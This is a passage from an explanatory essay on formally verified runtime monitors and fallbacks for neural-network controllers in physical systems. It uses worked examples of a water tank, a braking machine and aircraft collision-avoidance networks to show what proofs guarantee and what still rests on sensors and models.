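To find this condition, a theorem prover tries to prove that the model could have moved from the old measurements to the new ones. This isn't true of all possible measurements, so the prover cannot finish, and the goals it leaves unproved become the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer write that "goals, which remain open in the offline proof, are proved online through monitoring". They use "proved" loosely, since the machine settles these goals by reading a level sensor and a clock.

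The method uses three monitors, which act at different moments. Checking only that the level is below m would be easier, but by the time that check fails, the tank has overflowed. Suppose the 100-litre tank now holds 99 litres, and the controller makes a decision at least every 2 seconds.

- The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the valves. The highest flow allowed is (100 − 99)/2 = 0.5. If the network asks for 0.8, the monitor replaces this with an action already proved safe in the model, such as closing the inlet.
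- The model monitor checks what happened. If the network chose a flow of 0.3, the tank should hold 99.6 litres after 2 seconds. If the sensor shows 99.9, the tank is not behaving like the model, and the fallback takes over. (In practice the monitor has to allow a little slack.)
- The prediction monitor allows in advance for a limited deviation. If the true flow may exceed the command by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could raise the level to 99 + 2 × 0.6 = 100.2, so the monitor allows at most 0.4.

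The table separates what each monitor takes from proof, from measurement and from trust.

| Monitor | Proved in advance | Measured at run time | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | An allowed flow cannot overfill the model tank before the next decision | The level and the commanded flow | The level sensor, and that the valves obey |
| Model | If the tank starts safe and every pair of measurements fits the model, it is safe at each measurement | The level before and after, the flow, and the time | The level sensor and the clock |
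| Prediction | The tank stays safe under any deviation within the limit | The level and the commanded flow | The limit on deviations, and the fallback |

These checks can catch problems that nobody listed, such as the person in the padded coat, who returned half the usual echo. The stopping machine would receive an echo of 0.05 from 13 metres away and 0.15 from 11 metres. In the model, an obstacle's echo rises by 0.2 for every 2 metres the machine travels, so the second reading should have been 0.25. A model monitor would detect this mismatch from the two readings, without any information about coats, whereas a shift detector would need many more readings. If the monitor's fallback is to brake, the machine stops 5 metres short of the person on a dry floor. Without the monitor, it might not have started to brake until it was 5 metres away.

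### Moving a check from run time into the proof

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed that one of these checks can be made before deployment. One of their examples is a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. They prove that, in every state covered by the model's safety proof, the network's command satisfies the condition that a controller monitor would check. The monitor would then never have to intervene, and the model's safety proof also applies to the network. That proof has no time limit, whereas following sets of states step by step usually covers only a fixed period.

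They applied the method to networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For intruders in level flight, they examined eight cases, one for each piece of advice the network might have given just before, except "clear of conflict". Two cases were safe and six were not. In one of the failures, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision followed 6 seconds later. They also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the proof attempt showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

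Teuber and colleagues say their method verifies the network "a priori", in contrast to enforcing safety "a posteriori" at run time. They mean before and after deployment. In the same loose sense, a man who undermined his house could have known a priori that it would fall. The proof that the network satisfies the condition is also a priori in the stricter sense, since it is mathematics. But the conclusion that the cars won't collide still depends on a model of how cars move.

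Proof can cover more of the chain than this. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to connect the model's safety proof to the program that actually runs, and the result was tested on robot hardware. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues describe the remaining assumption as the physical environment's faithfulness to the model, which verified monitors check at run time.

### What the fallback and the sensors have to do

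A monitor that detects a problem is useful only if something can still be done about it. The same difficulty arose for networks that abstain. Mitsch and Platzer state that their fallback is provably safe only if the real system stays within some limit of the model. If there is no limit on how far the system can depart from the model, no guarantee is possible, and the fallback is just the best the machine can do.

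For example, on a dry floor the stopping machine should slow from 10 to about 8.3 metres per second in the first 0.2 seconds of braking, but on oil with μ = 0.5 it slows only to about 9.0. A model monitor would detect the difference, but the machine is already braking as hard as it can, and if it started braking 10 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle. A prediction monitor that allowed for such a floor would have made the machine brake earlier, at any distance below about 12.2 metres. However, someone would have had to set the monitor's friction limit at 0.5 instead of 0.6, and a future spill could be even more slippery.

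*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* describes a demonstration of a more familiar fallback, in which an aircraft broke off its landing at a vertiport because puppets representing people were on the ground. Breaking off a landing is sensible if the air above is clear and the aircraft has enough power left to climb, and both are further facts about the surroundings.

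A reader can prove that, at every step of the monitoring program, either the measurements fit the model or the fallback is in control. Someone could still argue that this gives a monitored machine a different kind of a priori guarantee. But to apply the proof to a device, the engineer needs evidence that the chip running the monitor works, which is the implementation premise again. Even on a perfect chip, the proof doesn't guarantee that the tank won't overflow.

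Suppose the float in the tank sits slightly too low, so that the sensor shows 99 litres when there are 99.5. The controller chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second, which the monitor allows. Two seconds later the sensor shows exactly 100, as the model predicts, but the 100-litre tank has overflowed by half a litre. All the monitor's conditions still hold, because it compares each reading with the previous one and both contain the same error. Mitsch and Platzer explain how to build some sensor error into the model, but to find out that this float is wrong by half a litre, someone has to measure the water in the tank directly.
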